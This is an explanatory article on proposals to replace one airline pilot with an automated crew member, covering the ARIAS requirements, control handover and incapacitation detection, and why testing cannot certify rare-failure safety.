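# Automated systems as flight crew members: design requirements for degraded operation, runtime monitoring, explanation and rare conditions

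## The two-pilot cockpit and the proposals to reduce it

An automated crew member is an automated system that takes over the tasks and responsibilities of one of an airliner's pilots. No airliner in service carries one. The idea is part of a set of proposals for reduced-crew operations, meaning flights with fewer pilots at the controls than the two now required, for some or all of the flight. An autopilot holds a height, a heading or a programmed route and hands the aircraft back when it cannot. A second pilot does much more, and a system that replaces one must do the rest of the job too. NASA paid the engineering company Honeywell and the research institute SRI International to work out what this would demand. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) reports their findings. The work is usually called ARIAS, after its project,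 Assurance Reasoning for Increasingly Autonomous Systems.

### How two pilots share the work

At any moment, one pilot is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who checks the instruments, speaks to air traffic control and challenges errors. The roles don't depend on rank. The captain and first officer can swap them, so both must be competent in each. They communicate largely in short commands. The pilot flying asks for the landing gear or a change of autopilot mode, and the pilot monitoring makes the change and checks that it takes effect. They announce any transfer of control aloud ("your airplane", "my airplane"). John Rushby's talk *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* contrasts this habit with present automation, which hands the pilot a difficult situation without warning. Rushby is SRI's member of the ARIAS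 team, and his talk summarizes the team's argument.

Alves and colleagues suggest that second opinions may be the whole reason for having two pilots. On a routine flight, standard procedures cover nearly everything and the pilot monitoring agrees at once, so a second opinion adds little. It is more useful in an abnormal situation, when the two pilots may have to confer before either knows which procedure applies.

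A second opinion also has to reach the person who needs it. In December 1978, United Airlines flight 173, a DC-8 with a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer, was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the crew noticed a problem with the landing gear. The captain kept the aircraft circling near the airport for about an hour while they looked into it and prepared the cabin for a rough landing. The other two knew that the fuel was running down and mentioned it, but they did not press the point and the captain did not act on it. The engines stopped for lack of fuel and the aircraft crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

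Airlines responded with crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to share tasks, state who is in control, and raise and listen to objections. It covers teamwork rather than the technical skill of flying. Rushby reduces it to a few rules: crews should share tasks sensibly, coordinate clearly, listen to every opinion, and make sure that someone is always flying the plane. The last rule needs teaching because a technical problem can take up the whole crew's attention.

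### The two proposals

The working definitions of both proposals come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* defines eMCO as flights in which one pilot sits at the controls for extended periods of cruise while the other pilot or pilots rest. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would come later and put one pilot in charge for the whole flight. EASA asks that both be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flights.

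EASA attached many conditions to the first proposal. The aircraft would have to be certified for this kind of operation, with simplified pilot tasks, automation that manages aircraft failures, and a way to detect that the lone pilot has become incapacitated. A strengthened control centre on the ground would support the flight. The conditions also include mental-health screening for pilots and a solution for the lone pilot's toilet breaks. The crew could return to two pilots at any time unless one of them was incapacitated, which is one of the more likely reasons for needing a second pilot quickly.

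Most of the savings would come from long flights, on which airlines now put a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay at the controls while the others sleep. If one pilot were allowed to fly the cruise alone, a crew of two could take turns resting and cover some flights that now need three. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, similarly describes the proposal as a way to stretch the legal limits on flight time by prolonging rest on board. It regards single-pilot operations as the industry's intended next step.

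Advocates also argue that extra rest would reduce fatigue. They say the technology is coming anyway, according to Francis (2025) in *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck*, an article for the American pilots' union ALPA. Alves and colleagues mention lower costs and the removal of human error.

The fullest reply is *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, an August 2025 working paper by the international federations of airline pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA). The federations say that the proposal is based on economics and solves no existing safety problem. They also doubt the economic case and expect operators' costs to rise, but they give no figures. EASA's terms of reference contain no figures either.

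Their safety objections are more specific. The remaining pilot would have more work and tire faster. Nobody would be there to take over at once if that pilot fell ill, or to notice a gradual decline in the pilot's judgement. Rest on board is often poor, and a pilot woken from it may be groggy for a while, a state known as sleep inertia. The objectors add that, in the longer term, young pilots would fly less with experienced ones, which is how they learn much of the trade. They also say categorically that automation cannot compensate for the missing pilot. This is the weakest part of the paper, because it draws a conclusion about all future systems from what present ones have not been shown to do.

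Pilots' unions have jobs to protect, so it is useful that a manufacturer has made one of the same points. AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative* reports that the Airbus executive Christian Scherer considers single-pilot operations "technologically feasible" but in effect the same as having no pilots, because the aircraft's systems must be able to cope if the one pilot is incapacitated. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, called the initiative "insane" and pointed to a near-collision that a two-pilot crew had recently averted. The two men disagree about whether to go ahead, but Scherer concedes that the automation would have to keep the aircraft safe, at least for a time, without a pilot.

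### EASA's study

EASA commissioned a study of both proposals with funding from the EU's Horizon Europe research programme. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) began work in late 2022. It consulted aircraft manufacturers and ran surveys, workshops and simulator experiments on normal flight, equipment failures, fatigue and in-flight rest. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) covers the experiments on workload, situational awareness and decision making in normal operations and during failures. The consortium studied single-pilot operations in less depth, using a generic description to identify gaps and open issues, which was enough for a first list of risks.

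EASA reports that the research, which used today's cockpit as the reference, could not sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations are as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The agency names five main areas of concern: monitoring for pilot incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physiological needs.

Only cross-checking is a task the absent pilot would normally have performed. The other four concern the human body, but most of them also place demands on the automation. Even in the modest version of the idea, the system flies with nobody watching it while the lone pilot is in the toilet, unconscious or asleep. If the resting pilot comes back half awake to an emergency, the system may have to keep control of the aircraft for some minutes more.

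How much the study proves is open to argument. The three federations quote its final report and go on to say that the risks are beyond tolerable levels, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can yet demonstrate equivalent safety. The finding also concerns present cockpits, so it provides little evidence about an aircraft with the automation that EASA's own conditions called for. The *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the contractor's and not necessarily the agency's. But in certification the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the change, so the failure to demonstrate equivalent safety was enough to stop it. EASA said that the result matched its expectations. FLYER reported after publication in June 2025 that ECA took the result to mean that plans for single-pilot airliners were on hold for the time being.

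### What the regulators have decided

On commercial flights, European rules still require two pilots at the controls of every turbojet and of any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. A single pilot may fly on instruments or at night only in turboprops with nine or fewer passenger seats.

EASA has scaled back its plans to change this rule in steps. It opened rulemaking task RMT.0739 to make extended minimum-crew operations possible. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the agency moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. After the study, EASA said that its rulemaking would concentrate on advanced cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots, and that any later step would depend on data from those flights. The task is now titled as a framework for "smart cockpits", and EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)*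 (2026) lists it as on hold. No rulemaking is therefore active even on the reduced plan, and the 2030 date looks doubtful.

Work on artificial intelligence in aviation is proceeding separately. The same plan lists a task on the trustworthiness of such systems as ongoing, with the first decisions due in 2027. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency has published initial proposals. The proposed rules concern how to approve the technology and would not change the number of pilots.

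In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has refused to permit reduced-crew operations. Its then Administrator, Mike Whitaker, said the agency had no intention of allowing them when it updates the rules that require two pilots, according to Broderick's *FAA Chief Reiterates Agency’s Stance Against Reduced-Crew Operations*. Whitaker has since left, and members of Congress have been pressing his successor to keep refusing. Congressman Garamendi's office announced a letter from more than 150 members of Congress urging the FAA and the Department of Transportation to reject the European concept. FLYING's *Senators Urge Transportation Secretary to Oppose Single-Pilot Flights* describes a similar appeal by 45 senators, who also want the United States to argue against the idea at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets standards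 for international air travel.

ICAO's Assembly met in Montréal in September and October 2025, and the federations' paper was among its documents. ICAO's *Technical Commission Report* (2025) lists six resolutions, on subjects from radio spectrum to the replacement of halon in fire extinguishers, and none of their titles mentions crew numbers. This leaves the proposals without an international standard to build on, though it is not an endorsement of either side. A reduced-crew flight that crosses borders would need other countries to accept it.

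### The assumption that the proposals remove

The debate over the number of pilots rests on the assumption that a pilot can take over when the autopilot goes wrong. Safety assessments of autopilots have to cover such failures, and the usual response is that the autopilot disconnects and a pilot flies the aircraft. Alves and colleagues point out that current practice implicitly counts this as a safe action. Formal hazard analyses mostly do not examine whether the pilot can take over at that moment. The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which followed such a disconnection, suggests that the action may not be safe even with two pilots at the controls.

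Engineers call a system that may stop when it detects trouble "fail-stop", and one that must keep working "fail-operational". An autopilot can be fail-stop when two alert pilots are there to take over, but an automated crew member has to be fail-operational because the one human may be busy, ill or out of the cockpit. Safety analysts often count the risk of a critical failure only over the period in which it would be dangerous, such as the last few minutes before landing. For a system that has to work throughout the flight, they must count the risk over the whole flight. If the period grows from three minutes to ten hours, it is 200 times as long, and at a constant small failure rate the chance of a failure is about 200 times as high. To bring that chance back down, designers would have to cut the failure rate by the same factor or add redundant equipment.

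Researchers had identified this difficulty before the ARIAS project reported. *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016) summarises two days of discussion among NASA, industry and universities. The participants judged teamwork between humans and machines to be the largest barrier to certification standards for autonomous systems. They also asked how to reach high levels of assurance without a human in the traditional safety role, and noted that nobody knows exactly how much that human contributes. Accident reports record pilots' failures, but the many small problems that pilots correct on normal flights are much less well recorded. Without a measure of the second pilot's contribution, supporters and opponents of smaller crews will both find it hard to say what "equivalent" safety would mean.

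### The ARIAS report and its four challenges

Devesh Bhatt of Honeywell said at that workshop that humans are bad at monitoring and that single-pilot flight would need automation that works as a colleague. He later co-wrote the ARIAS report of May 2018 with Erin Alves, Brendan Hall, Kevin Driscoll and Anitha Murugesan of Honeywell, and Rushby of SRI. NASA had asked them how using an automated system to reduce or eliminate a human's role in the cockpit changes the safety requirements, the methods of assurance, the architecture of the aircraft's systems, and the techniques for checking them.

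Alves and colleagues call the automated crew member an "increasingly autonomous (IA) system" and choose to study the middle of the range, where the system acts mostly by itself but a human is still present. They consider this harder in many ways than either extreme, and mention that some researchers on self-driving cars think the human side of the problem is intractable. Rushby describes the typical case as a long flight with two pilots, in which one sleeps and the other flies with help from "the box". Alves and colleagues collect considerations and open questions under four challenges, but do not recommend a particular design for the box.

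They call the first "integration and autonomy". Today's automation consists of separate specialized systems: an autopilot, an autothrottle, engine controls and a flight management system. The pilots coordinate these systems throughout the flight, and also work the radios, watch the weather and keep track of which procedure applies. Much of what they know is tacit, so it is hard to write down for a machine. Alves and colleagues see three ways to program a machine to do this work: write explicit requirements for every phase and procedure, train a system on the behaviour of human pilots, or give it a model of a complete flight from which it plans its actions as it goes. They expect the first two, especially machine learning, to be brittle in unforeseen circumstances. They note that a system may well learn emergency procedures, but only the ones it has seen.

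Crew resource management is the second challenge. The automated crew member would have to take part in it as a human would, by querying a doubtful command, giving reasons for its own actions, and offering to hold the aircraft level while the pilot looks for a fault. Sometimes it would have to persuade the pilot that he or she is wrong, which the crew of United 173 failed to do. A monitor can check a few of the principles, for example that at every moment either the human or the system has accepted responsibility for flying. The paper identifies no way to establish whether the two can hold a productive conversation except through simulation, experiment and experience.

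The third requirement, which they call "Never give up", is that automation must not simply disconnect when a situation exceeds what it was certified for. The pilot may be fighting a cockpit fire, so the system must keep flying in conditions for which nobody has certified it and, in some cases, nobody could. They would relax the certification requirements for such moments, but they warn that manufacturers might use the relaxed rules to avoid the strict ones in cases that are merely difficult, and that the system might enter the emergency mode when it should not.

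Discussing the fourth, unconventional implementations, requires three terms. A fault is a defect in a system, and a failure is an occasion when the system behaves wrongly. For example, software that mishandles southern latitudes has a fault from the day it is written but does not fail until an aircraft using it crosses the equator. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true, usually that the system is safe.

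Current guidelines for airborne software, chiefly DO-178C, contain no such explicit argument. They prescribe activities and the evidence that developers carried them out, and leave the reader to infer why this should make the software safe. This approach has worked for conventional software, where engineers can trace each requirement to readable code and check that their tests exercise all of it. A neural network has training examples and a large number of numerical weights in place of requirements and readable code. Engineers can test every line of the program that runs the network and still find out almost nothing about whether the network has learned the right thing.

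Programs that search for a plan pose a milder problem. The search may run out of time, but a plan is fairly easy to check once found. For all these techniques, Alves and colleagues want the argument written out as an assurance case so that others can challenge it. They suspect that the most plausible systems will be conservative ones, in which engineers automate new tasks but still start from written requirements.

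## What an automated crew member must do, and who has control

An automated crew member must coordinate the aircraft's separate systems, as the pilots do now. To do this, it needs a model of how those systems affect one another and up-to-date information about the whole situation, including what the human pilot and air traffic control are doing.

An electrical failure on a Boeing 737 shows why this is hard. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, describe what happens when the shaft driving one engine's generator breaks and the other side cannot pick up the load. Many warning lights come on, and three of them lead to different checklists. The aircraft then switches off equipment to save power, without indicating to the pilots what is off. If a cooling fan loses power, one of the two air-conditioning units may trip,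 and if both trip, the cabin slowly loses pressure. A light for the pressure controller may also come on, but its checklist ends with the pilot closing a valve that is already closed. No single warning light shows that the pressure problem is electrical, so the pilot has to work that out and keep resetting the air-conditioning units to keep the cabin pressurized.

### From pilots' tasks to requirements

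Alves and colleagues derived their requirements by studying what two pilots do now. They interviewed a consulting pilot with experience of two-pilot corporate jets and worked through three situations. In the first, an aircraft cruising from Seattle to Phoenix has a blocked airspeed sensor and then encounters icing. In the second, controllers change the runway during the approach to Phoenix. The third is an emergency landing with one pilot incapacitated and no other airport within 25 miles. For each small task, the team recorded what triggers it, what information it needs, what it produces and how the pilots behave.

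They then wrote sample requirements in a restricted form of English that software can also interpret. Each one states what must be true of the system under a given condition. American rules, for example, require an aircraft over a congested area to stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 2,000 feet horizontally. When the automated crew member is the pilot flying, it must plan its descent to respect this limit. When it is the pilot monitoring, it must alert the crew if the aircraft descends to the limit. Most tasks need a separate requirement for each role because the human and the system can swap roles.

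An appendix sorts the requirements into three groups:

- **Information.** The system must know what the pilot normally does in each procedure and when to expect a departure from it. It must also keep track of which tasks the pilot has started and which are waiting.
- **Functions.** The system must be able to fly the aircraft "manually", without the autopilot. It must check that the pilot is responsive, and compare the pilot's actions with standard procedure.
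- **Communication.** The system must query an ambiguous instruction and remind the pilot of a task that something more urgent interrupted. If the pilot doesn't respond, it must make its alerts more urgent.

Most of these examples concern the human pilot, about whom current automation has very little information. Alves and colleagues note that cockpit alerts are designed as if pilots were always vigilant and understood every mode of the automation. A human crew member, by contrast, notices when a colleague is busy and either waits or speaks up.

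Some of the requirements are far from complete. Several time limits appear only as "XX", including how long a pilot may stay silent before the system treats this as a failure to respond. Other requirements use terms that need definitions. For example, the system must abandon a landing if the approach is not stable, the runway is obstructed, or the aircraft is not in a safe position to touch down, among other conditions. Alves and colleagues don't define "safe position", and they define "stable" only partly: the aircraft must be set up for landing, fly no more than 20 knots above its reference speed, and descend at no more than 1,000 feet per minute. Pilots' tacit knowledge also makes the requirements harder to write. A slow loss of airspeed can mean ice on the wings, but how much loss should worry the pilot depends on the type of aircraft.

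The system can read data directly from the sensors, which avoids display errors and misread dials. But it may then have different data from the pilot, who sees only the displays, and the two could disagree without either being able to identify the cause.

A list of requirements based on what pilots do today could carry over the faults of the present division of work between human and machine. NASA's *How To Make the Most of Your Human* criticizes that division, which gives each task to whichever does it better. It argues that designers should first ask why a human is needed in the cockpit, then allocate tasks to suit that role, and only then use automation to cover particular human weaknesses. Current duties are still a sensible starting point when regulators ask for safety equal to that of two pilots, because they show what somebody must take over. However, interviewing one corporate pilot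 is a weak basis for such a list, and Alves and colleagues say that a full set of requirements for a real system would take much more work.

### A suspected fuel leak

The most complete example in the ARIAS report is a suspected fuel leak, with the human flying and the system monitoring. When conditions indicate a possible leak, the system alerts the pilot to it and opens the fuel-leak checklist. It carries out the items in order and verifies each one. After each item, it reports what it has done and how many items remain. If it cannot carry out or verify an item, it reports this and goes on to the next.

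The requirement does not specify which conditions indicate a leak. A fuel reading that drops too quickly may mean a leak, a faulty gauge or an engine burning more fuel than usual. The system would have to compare the fuel in the tanks with the flow to the engines and with the amount the flight plan predicts. It would also need an alert threshold high enough to avoid repeatedly interrupting the pilot with false alarms, but low enough that someone can act before the aircraft loses a lot of fuel.

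The rule for a failed item is also doubtful. Alves and colleagues say in the accompanying text that the system should judge whether to continue, start again, or ask the pilot or air traffic control. The written requirement omits this judgement and has the system move on to the next item. If the system failed to close a valve, and a later item transfers fuel on the assumption that the valve is closed, continuing could send more fuel to the leak. A safer requirement would list, for each item, the later items that depend on it.

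Elsewhere, Alves and colleagues require the system to get the pilot's agreement before it does anything the pilot has not asked for, but in the fuel-leak example it informs the pilot and starts work. One way to reconcile the two would be to let the system carry out easily reversed items by itself and wait for agreement on the rest, unless the pilot is not responding. This would keep the second opinion for the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

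The pilot can also work through the checklist while the system watches. The system then has to notice when the pilot skips an item or changes the order, and decide whether this was deliberate. Watching a human follow a procedure may be harder than following one, because the human can have good reasons to depart from it.

### What simulators show about losing a pilot

A fuel leak was also one of six failures in an experiment that Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center ran with the FAA. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarizes their 2017 paper. Thirty-six airline pilots, paired as 18 crews, flew between Denver and Albuquerque in a Boeing 737-800 simulator with a present-day cockpit and no new automation. Other failures included unreliable airspeed readings and a runaway rudder trim, which forces the pilot to push hard against the controls.

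The experimenters compared three arrangements. In the two-pilot flights, both pilots worked throughout. In the reduced-crew flights, one pilot rested in his seat, wearing a device that blocked the sights and sounds of the cockpit, until his colleague called him back. In the single-pilot flights, one pilot flew alone.

Every flight landed safely, even when a lone pilot had to deal with a failure. But during failures, lone pilots had a significantly higher workload than pilots in the other two arrangements, and they dropped tasks and left out steps. Two-pilot crews used checklists more accurately and held the flight path better. The pilots rated single-pilot flight unacceptable for safety even when nothing went wrong, and reduced-crew flight acceptable in normal conditions but not during failures. These ratings carry less weight than the recorded errors because they are opinions from people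 used to having a colleague. The team had not finished analysing the errors when it published, but it had found some in every arrangement, and more with one pilot than with a reduced crew.

Kramer and colleagues give detailed figures for the drive shaft failure, which occurred about 15 minutes before the descent. The experimenters had also disabled the aircraft's auxiliary generator. Six crews or lone pilots faced the failure in each arrangement.

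| Result, out of six flights | Two pilots | Reduced crew | Single pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct checklist first | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ran the correct checklist before landing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cabin lost pressure | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Declared an emergency | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Average time to start a checklist | about 100 seconds | 241 seconds | about 100 seconds |

The lone pilots started a checklist as quickly as the two-pilot crews, but it was less often the right one. If this difference is real, the second pilot helped mainly with the diagnosis. But the groups are so small that a gap between three successes and one could easily be chance. One lone pilot was so busy flying, talking to controllers and dealing with the electrical faults that he ran no checklist. The rules required oxygen masks when the cabin lost pressure, but none of the three lone pilots affected put one on, and neither did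 two of the four two-pilot crews affected.

Having two pilots did not guarantee good decisions. After the failure, the aircraft was no longer authorized to fly the planned satellite-based arrival, yet seven of the 18 flights continued with it, split almost evenly across the three arrangements. All six lone pilots declared an emergency, but three of the two-pilot crews never discussed whether to do so. An automated crew member that only matched the average human colleague would therefore miss some serious errors.

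Later experiments have focused on workload. Hong, Tian and colleagues (2024) had 46 pilots fly low-visibility approaches in a 737 simulator, both in a two-pilot crew and alone, to study how professional ability affects workload. Gao (2024) compared 57 pilots in different roles and crew sizes, and found higher mental workload when they acted as pilot flying in a crew. A fair comparison of crew sizes therefore has to account for each pilot's role. The NASA experiment and the simulator work by Rutten and colleagues for EASA measured the effect of removing a pilot from today's cockpit, but did not test whether an automated crew member would make up for the absence.

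### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Even a system that could do all of these tasks would need to know when each one is its job. Alves and colleagues take four concepts from earlier research on human-machine cooperation. Ability means having the skill, information and access to the controls that a task requires. Authority is the right to decide and act. Control is actual influence over the aircraft at a given moment. Responsibility is the duty to see that a task is done and to answer for the result.

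Responsibility, authority, ability and control should fit together. Nobody should be responsible for a task without the authority to do it, or have authority over it without the ability to do it. But the four are easily mismatched. A captain asleep in the cabin is still responsible for the flight but has no control over it. On waking, the captain may have the authority to take over before knowing enough to do so well.

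Alves and colleagues define authority a little differently, as the requirement to carry out a task. They call it an "authority gap" when someone is required to act but does not. This can happen because nobody assigned the task clearly, or because one crew member missed a mode change and thinks the other is in charge. They describe a similar case in a turboprop. The pilot flying was looking for a way around thunderstorms and the pilot monitoring was struggling with a radio frequency, so neither reset the altimeters during the climb. The crew discovered the error when a controller asked for their altitude. Alves and colleagues also cite an earlier review of American reports, in which poor task management played a part in 79 of 324 accidents and 231 of 470 incidents.

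In an "authority overlap", it is unclear which of two parties is in charge, and they may work against each other. At Nagoya, Japan, a first officer accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The automation commanded a climb while he pushed the control column to lower the nose. On that aircraft, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot below 1,500 feet. The captain took over too late, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. The first officer had authority to land and was using his controls, but he did not have effective control of the aircraft.

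An "authority surprise" is an action that the other crew member did not expect, such as a sudden change of course, whether or not it was intentional. Aurora Flight Sciences built a robotic arm to operate a cockpit's existing controls, as part of a programme by the American defence research agency DARPA. In a video of the prototype, Alves and colleagues noticed that part of the arm pushed the control yoke forward and turned it for four seconds while the arm was doing something else. Such a bump can disconnect an autopilot, and they say bumps like this have led to the loss of at least two airliners.

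The pilots' spoken handover avoids much of this confusion, and Rushby wants automation to do at least this much. The pilot who says "your airplane" keeps flying until the other answers, which prevents a gap in control, and both then know who has the aircraft, which prevents an overlap. A monitor that checks only whether someone has accepted responsibility for flying would catch a gap but miss an overlap. To catch an overlap, it would also have to check that no more than one has accepted it.

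### A pilot who missed a clearance

The handover words alone don't ensure that the person taking over knows what is happening. In one ARIAS example, the pilot is out of the cockpit during an approach when air traffic control asks for a change of altitude, and the system complies. The pilot returns, sees the aircraft climbing, and asks for control to go back to the approach altitude. Alves and colleagues say the system must detect that the pilot missed the call, withhold control until it has briefed the pilot, and agree with the pilot on what to do next.

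In the terms above, the pilot has the skill to fly but lacks a vital piece of information and so, for the moment, the ability to decide well. The system has that information and is in control. It is reasonable for the system to withhold control if it does so only for as long as it takes to brief the pilot. In the drive-shaft experiment, briefing a returning pilot seems to have taken about 20 seconds, not counting a fixed two-minute delay that the experimenters imposed before he could return. Here, one sentence about the new altitude might be enough.

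Some evidence suggests that people can join a problem late and still be useful. NASA's Ames Research Center studied ground operators who help a lone pilot from a distance. *Pilot Situation Awareness and Its Implications for Single Pilot Operations* describes an experiment with 35 commercial pilots that compared operators who had some information about a flight before it needed help with operators who had none. Johnson, in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, reports no evidence that those without it performed worse. The ARIAS example is more dangerous because the pilot has an outdated picture of the flight and believes it is correct, whereas a ground operator who has just joined knows that he or she needs a briefing.

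If the pilot still wants control after a short briefing, the system should normally hand over. The system may have misheard the air traffic controller, and the ARIAS requirements allow for this by making it record its confidence in its speech recognition. The pilot may also have seen something outside that the system has not detected. If the system could refuse for as long as the pilot disagreed, it could use the briefing to overrule the pilot.

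### A pilot who has a seizure

In another ARIAS example, the pilot flying has a seizure and kicks the rudder pedal to its limit. The pilot has lost the ability to fly but still has authority and is still controlling the aircraft through the pedal. Alves and colleagues want the system to detect the abnormal input, establish with acceptable certainty that the pilot is incapacitated, and take over the flight controls. The system must keep announcing this until someone acknowledges it, and may send a distress call. If the pilot recovers and asks for control, the system must check that the pilot is fit to fly before handing it back.

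When the rudder is hard over, there is no time for a conversation, so the system must act on the evidence it has. The ARIAS requirements include checks for pilot responsiveness and unusual actions, and biometric measurements where appropriate. According to Werfelman, Bailey's team concluded that reduced-crew and single-pilot flight both require reliable monitoring for incapacitation.

In the NASA experiment, pilots facing the runaway rudder trim had to use considerable force to keep the aircraft under control. A detector that treated hard pedal pressure as a sign of a seizure might therefore take control from a healthy pilot who was correctly countering a fault.

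Alves and colleagues discuss a method by Sheridan and Parasuraman for deciding whether a human or a machine should respond to a failure. It weighs the probability and cost of each possible outcome, and one can apply it to this case. Let *p* be the probability that the pilot is incapacitated, given the evidence. Let *L* be the loss expected from leaving an incapacitated pilot in control, and *W* the loss expected from wrongly taking control from a fit one. Taking over is the better choice when

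*pL* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently *p* > *W*/(*L* + *W*).

Suppose a detector raises ten false alarms for every real incapacitation. After an alarm, *p* is then one in eleven, or about 9%. If a fit pilot can take control back at once, a wrongful takeover does little harm. If *W* is one-twentieth of *L*, the threshold is about 5%, so the system should take over. If the pilot cannot take control back, a wrongful takeover could be as disastrous as a missed incapacitation. The threshold then rises to 50%, and the same alarm would not justify locking the pilot out.

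### When the machine may refuse

The ARIAS requirements include cases where the system refuses a command. If the pilot asks for the speed brakes (panels on the wings that add drag) when the conditions for using them are not met, the system must not deploy them under one requirement and must ask whether the pilot is sure under another. Alves and colleagues do not say whether the pilot can then insist.

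They do suggest a lockout that the pilot can override by performing several actions while the system is in charge. This would suit both cases above. A pilot who has heard about the missed clearance and still disagrees could complete the sequence, but a pilot having a seizure almost certainly could not, so an involuntary kick at the rudder would not regain control. The sequence would have to be quick, however, because a pilot might need it when the system has failed close to the ground.

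It would not stop a pilot who intends to crash the aircraft, since the pilot could complete the sequence too. Alves and colleagues say that designers must choose, because a system has to be able to refuse the crew's commands to protect the aircraft against a malicious crew, but has to obey them if the crew is to override it when it fails. They conclude that no design can do both, and that only one party can have ultimate authority in any situation. They add that designers must settle who this is in advance, because whoever classifies the situation has the final say in practice.

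This argument is convincing when the system cannot distinguish the two situations. If it detects only that a conscious pilot is insisting on an action it classifies as dangerous, the pilot may be malicious or the system may be wrong, and it must follow the same rule in both cases. The argument is weaker when other evidence distinguishes them, as it often would with an unconscious pilot. In contested cases, letting the human override the system is the better rule for now. Locking the pilot out would require confidence that the system is wrong less often than the pilot, including in situations its designers did not foresee, and nobody has shown this. However, allowing the override would leave the aircraft with no protection against a determined, malicious pilot alone at the controls.

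Someone on the ground might settle the dispute instead. *Cyber Safety and Security for Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, a NASA paper, examines different degrees of delegating authority from the aircraft to ground staff, and the hazards of each. Sharing responsibility this way would make the data link critical to safety, so it would have to be both secure and reliable. If someone on the ground could overrule the pilot, an attacker would have a reason to impersonate them. The link may also fail during the emergency, so the aircraft would still need its own rule about who decides.

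## Why testing alone cannot show that such a system is safe

Whoever has the final say in the cockpit, a regulator has to be satisfied that the automated crew member will not itself cause an accident. Flying it for a long time and counting its failures cannot establish this, because the failures that matter are too rare to appear in any test a manufacturer could afford.

Under the American certification guidance in circular AC 25.1309, a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby puts that life at about 10⁹ (a billion) flight hours, roughly what 10,000 aircraft would fly in 30 years at nine hours a day. He estimates that a manufacturer can test for about 10⁵ (100,000) hours, or eleven years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

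### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the system completes all 100,000 test hours without a failure. Suppose also that it has a constant but unknown failure rate, λ per hour, so that its chance of flying *r* hours without a failure is e^(−λr). If nobody has any reason beforehand to favour one value of λ over another, an analyst can start by treating all values as equally likely, which statisticians call an uninformative prior. After *r* failure-free hours, Bayes' theorem gives λ the probability density r·e^(−λr), which favours low rates. The chance of surviving *n* more hours is the average of e^(−λn) over that density, taken over all values of λ from zero upwards:

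P(survive *n* more hours) = ∫ r·e^(−λr) · e^(−λn) dλ = *r*/(*r* + *n*)

The chance of surviving another 10⁵ hours without a failure is one half, and the chance of surviving 10⁹ hours is about 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000. Rushby calls these "about 50%" and "negligible". To have a 90% chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, the system would first have to fly 9 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is nine times the life of the fleet.

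The answer depends somewhat on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to low failure rates and changes the result to the square root of *r*/(*r* + *n*). The chance of surviving 10⁹ hours then rises a hundredfold to about 1%, which is still too low to support certification.

Rushby says that even high-fidelity simulation would not be enough to show that such a system is safe. A large computing centre might simulate a billion hours, but a simulator contains only the situations and equipment failures that its builders thought of. A clean record in simulation is evidence of safety only under those conditions, and someone would still have to show that the real world holds no dangerous ones that the builders missed.

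Another option is to lower the target. Alves and colleagues think autonomous systems in unpredictable surroundings could plausibly aim to be "at least as good as a human", while conventional systems continue to meet today's standard. For cars, they suggest more than 165,000 miles between crashes, a distance that 100 test cars could cover in less than a week. Matching an airline crew is a much harder standard. Airliners have fewer than one fatal accident per million flights, and a test of 10⁵ hours would cover only about 50,000 two-hour flights. An automated crew member several times more dangerous than a human crew would probably complete such a test without an accident.

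### Confidence that the system has no faults

Regulators nonetheless certify software for airliners, and the results have been good. Much of their confidence comes from the way engineers develop and check the software. A system that contains no faults cannot fail because of one, however long it flies, so evidence that there are no faults applies to the whole life of the fleet. Rushby expresses this as

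P(survive *n*) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − p_F|f)ⁿ

Here, *n* is the number of flight hours and p_nf is the probability that the system is nonfaulty. Experts form p_nf as a degree of belief by examining the requirements, design, code and development records. The term p_F|f is the probability that the system fails in any one hour if it contains a fault. The formula treats the hours as independent.

Suppose that the experts settle on a 90% probability that the system has no faults (p_nf = 0.9), and that a faulty version would fail once in a million hours on average. A faulty version then has about a 90% chance of getting through the first 10⁵ hours without failing, so the system's overall chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 99%. Over 10⁹ hours, the whole life of the fleet, a faulty version is practically certain to fail, so the overall chance falls to 90%. Based on the test record alone, that chance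 was only one in 10,000.

### Learning from early service

A 90% chance that a system has no faults is not enough by itself. Rushby points out that if regulators approved ten aircraft types on this basis, they should expect one to have faults. Regulators therefore also want some assurance that a faulty system would survive, and this can come only from a record of flying without failures.

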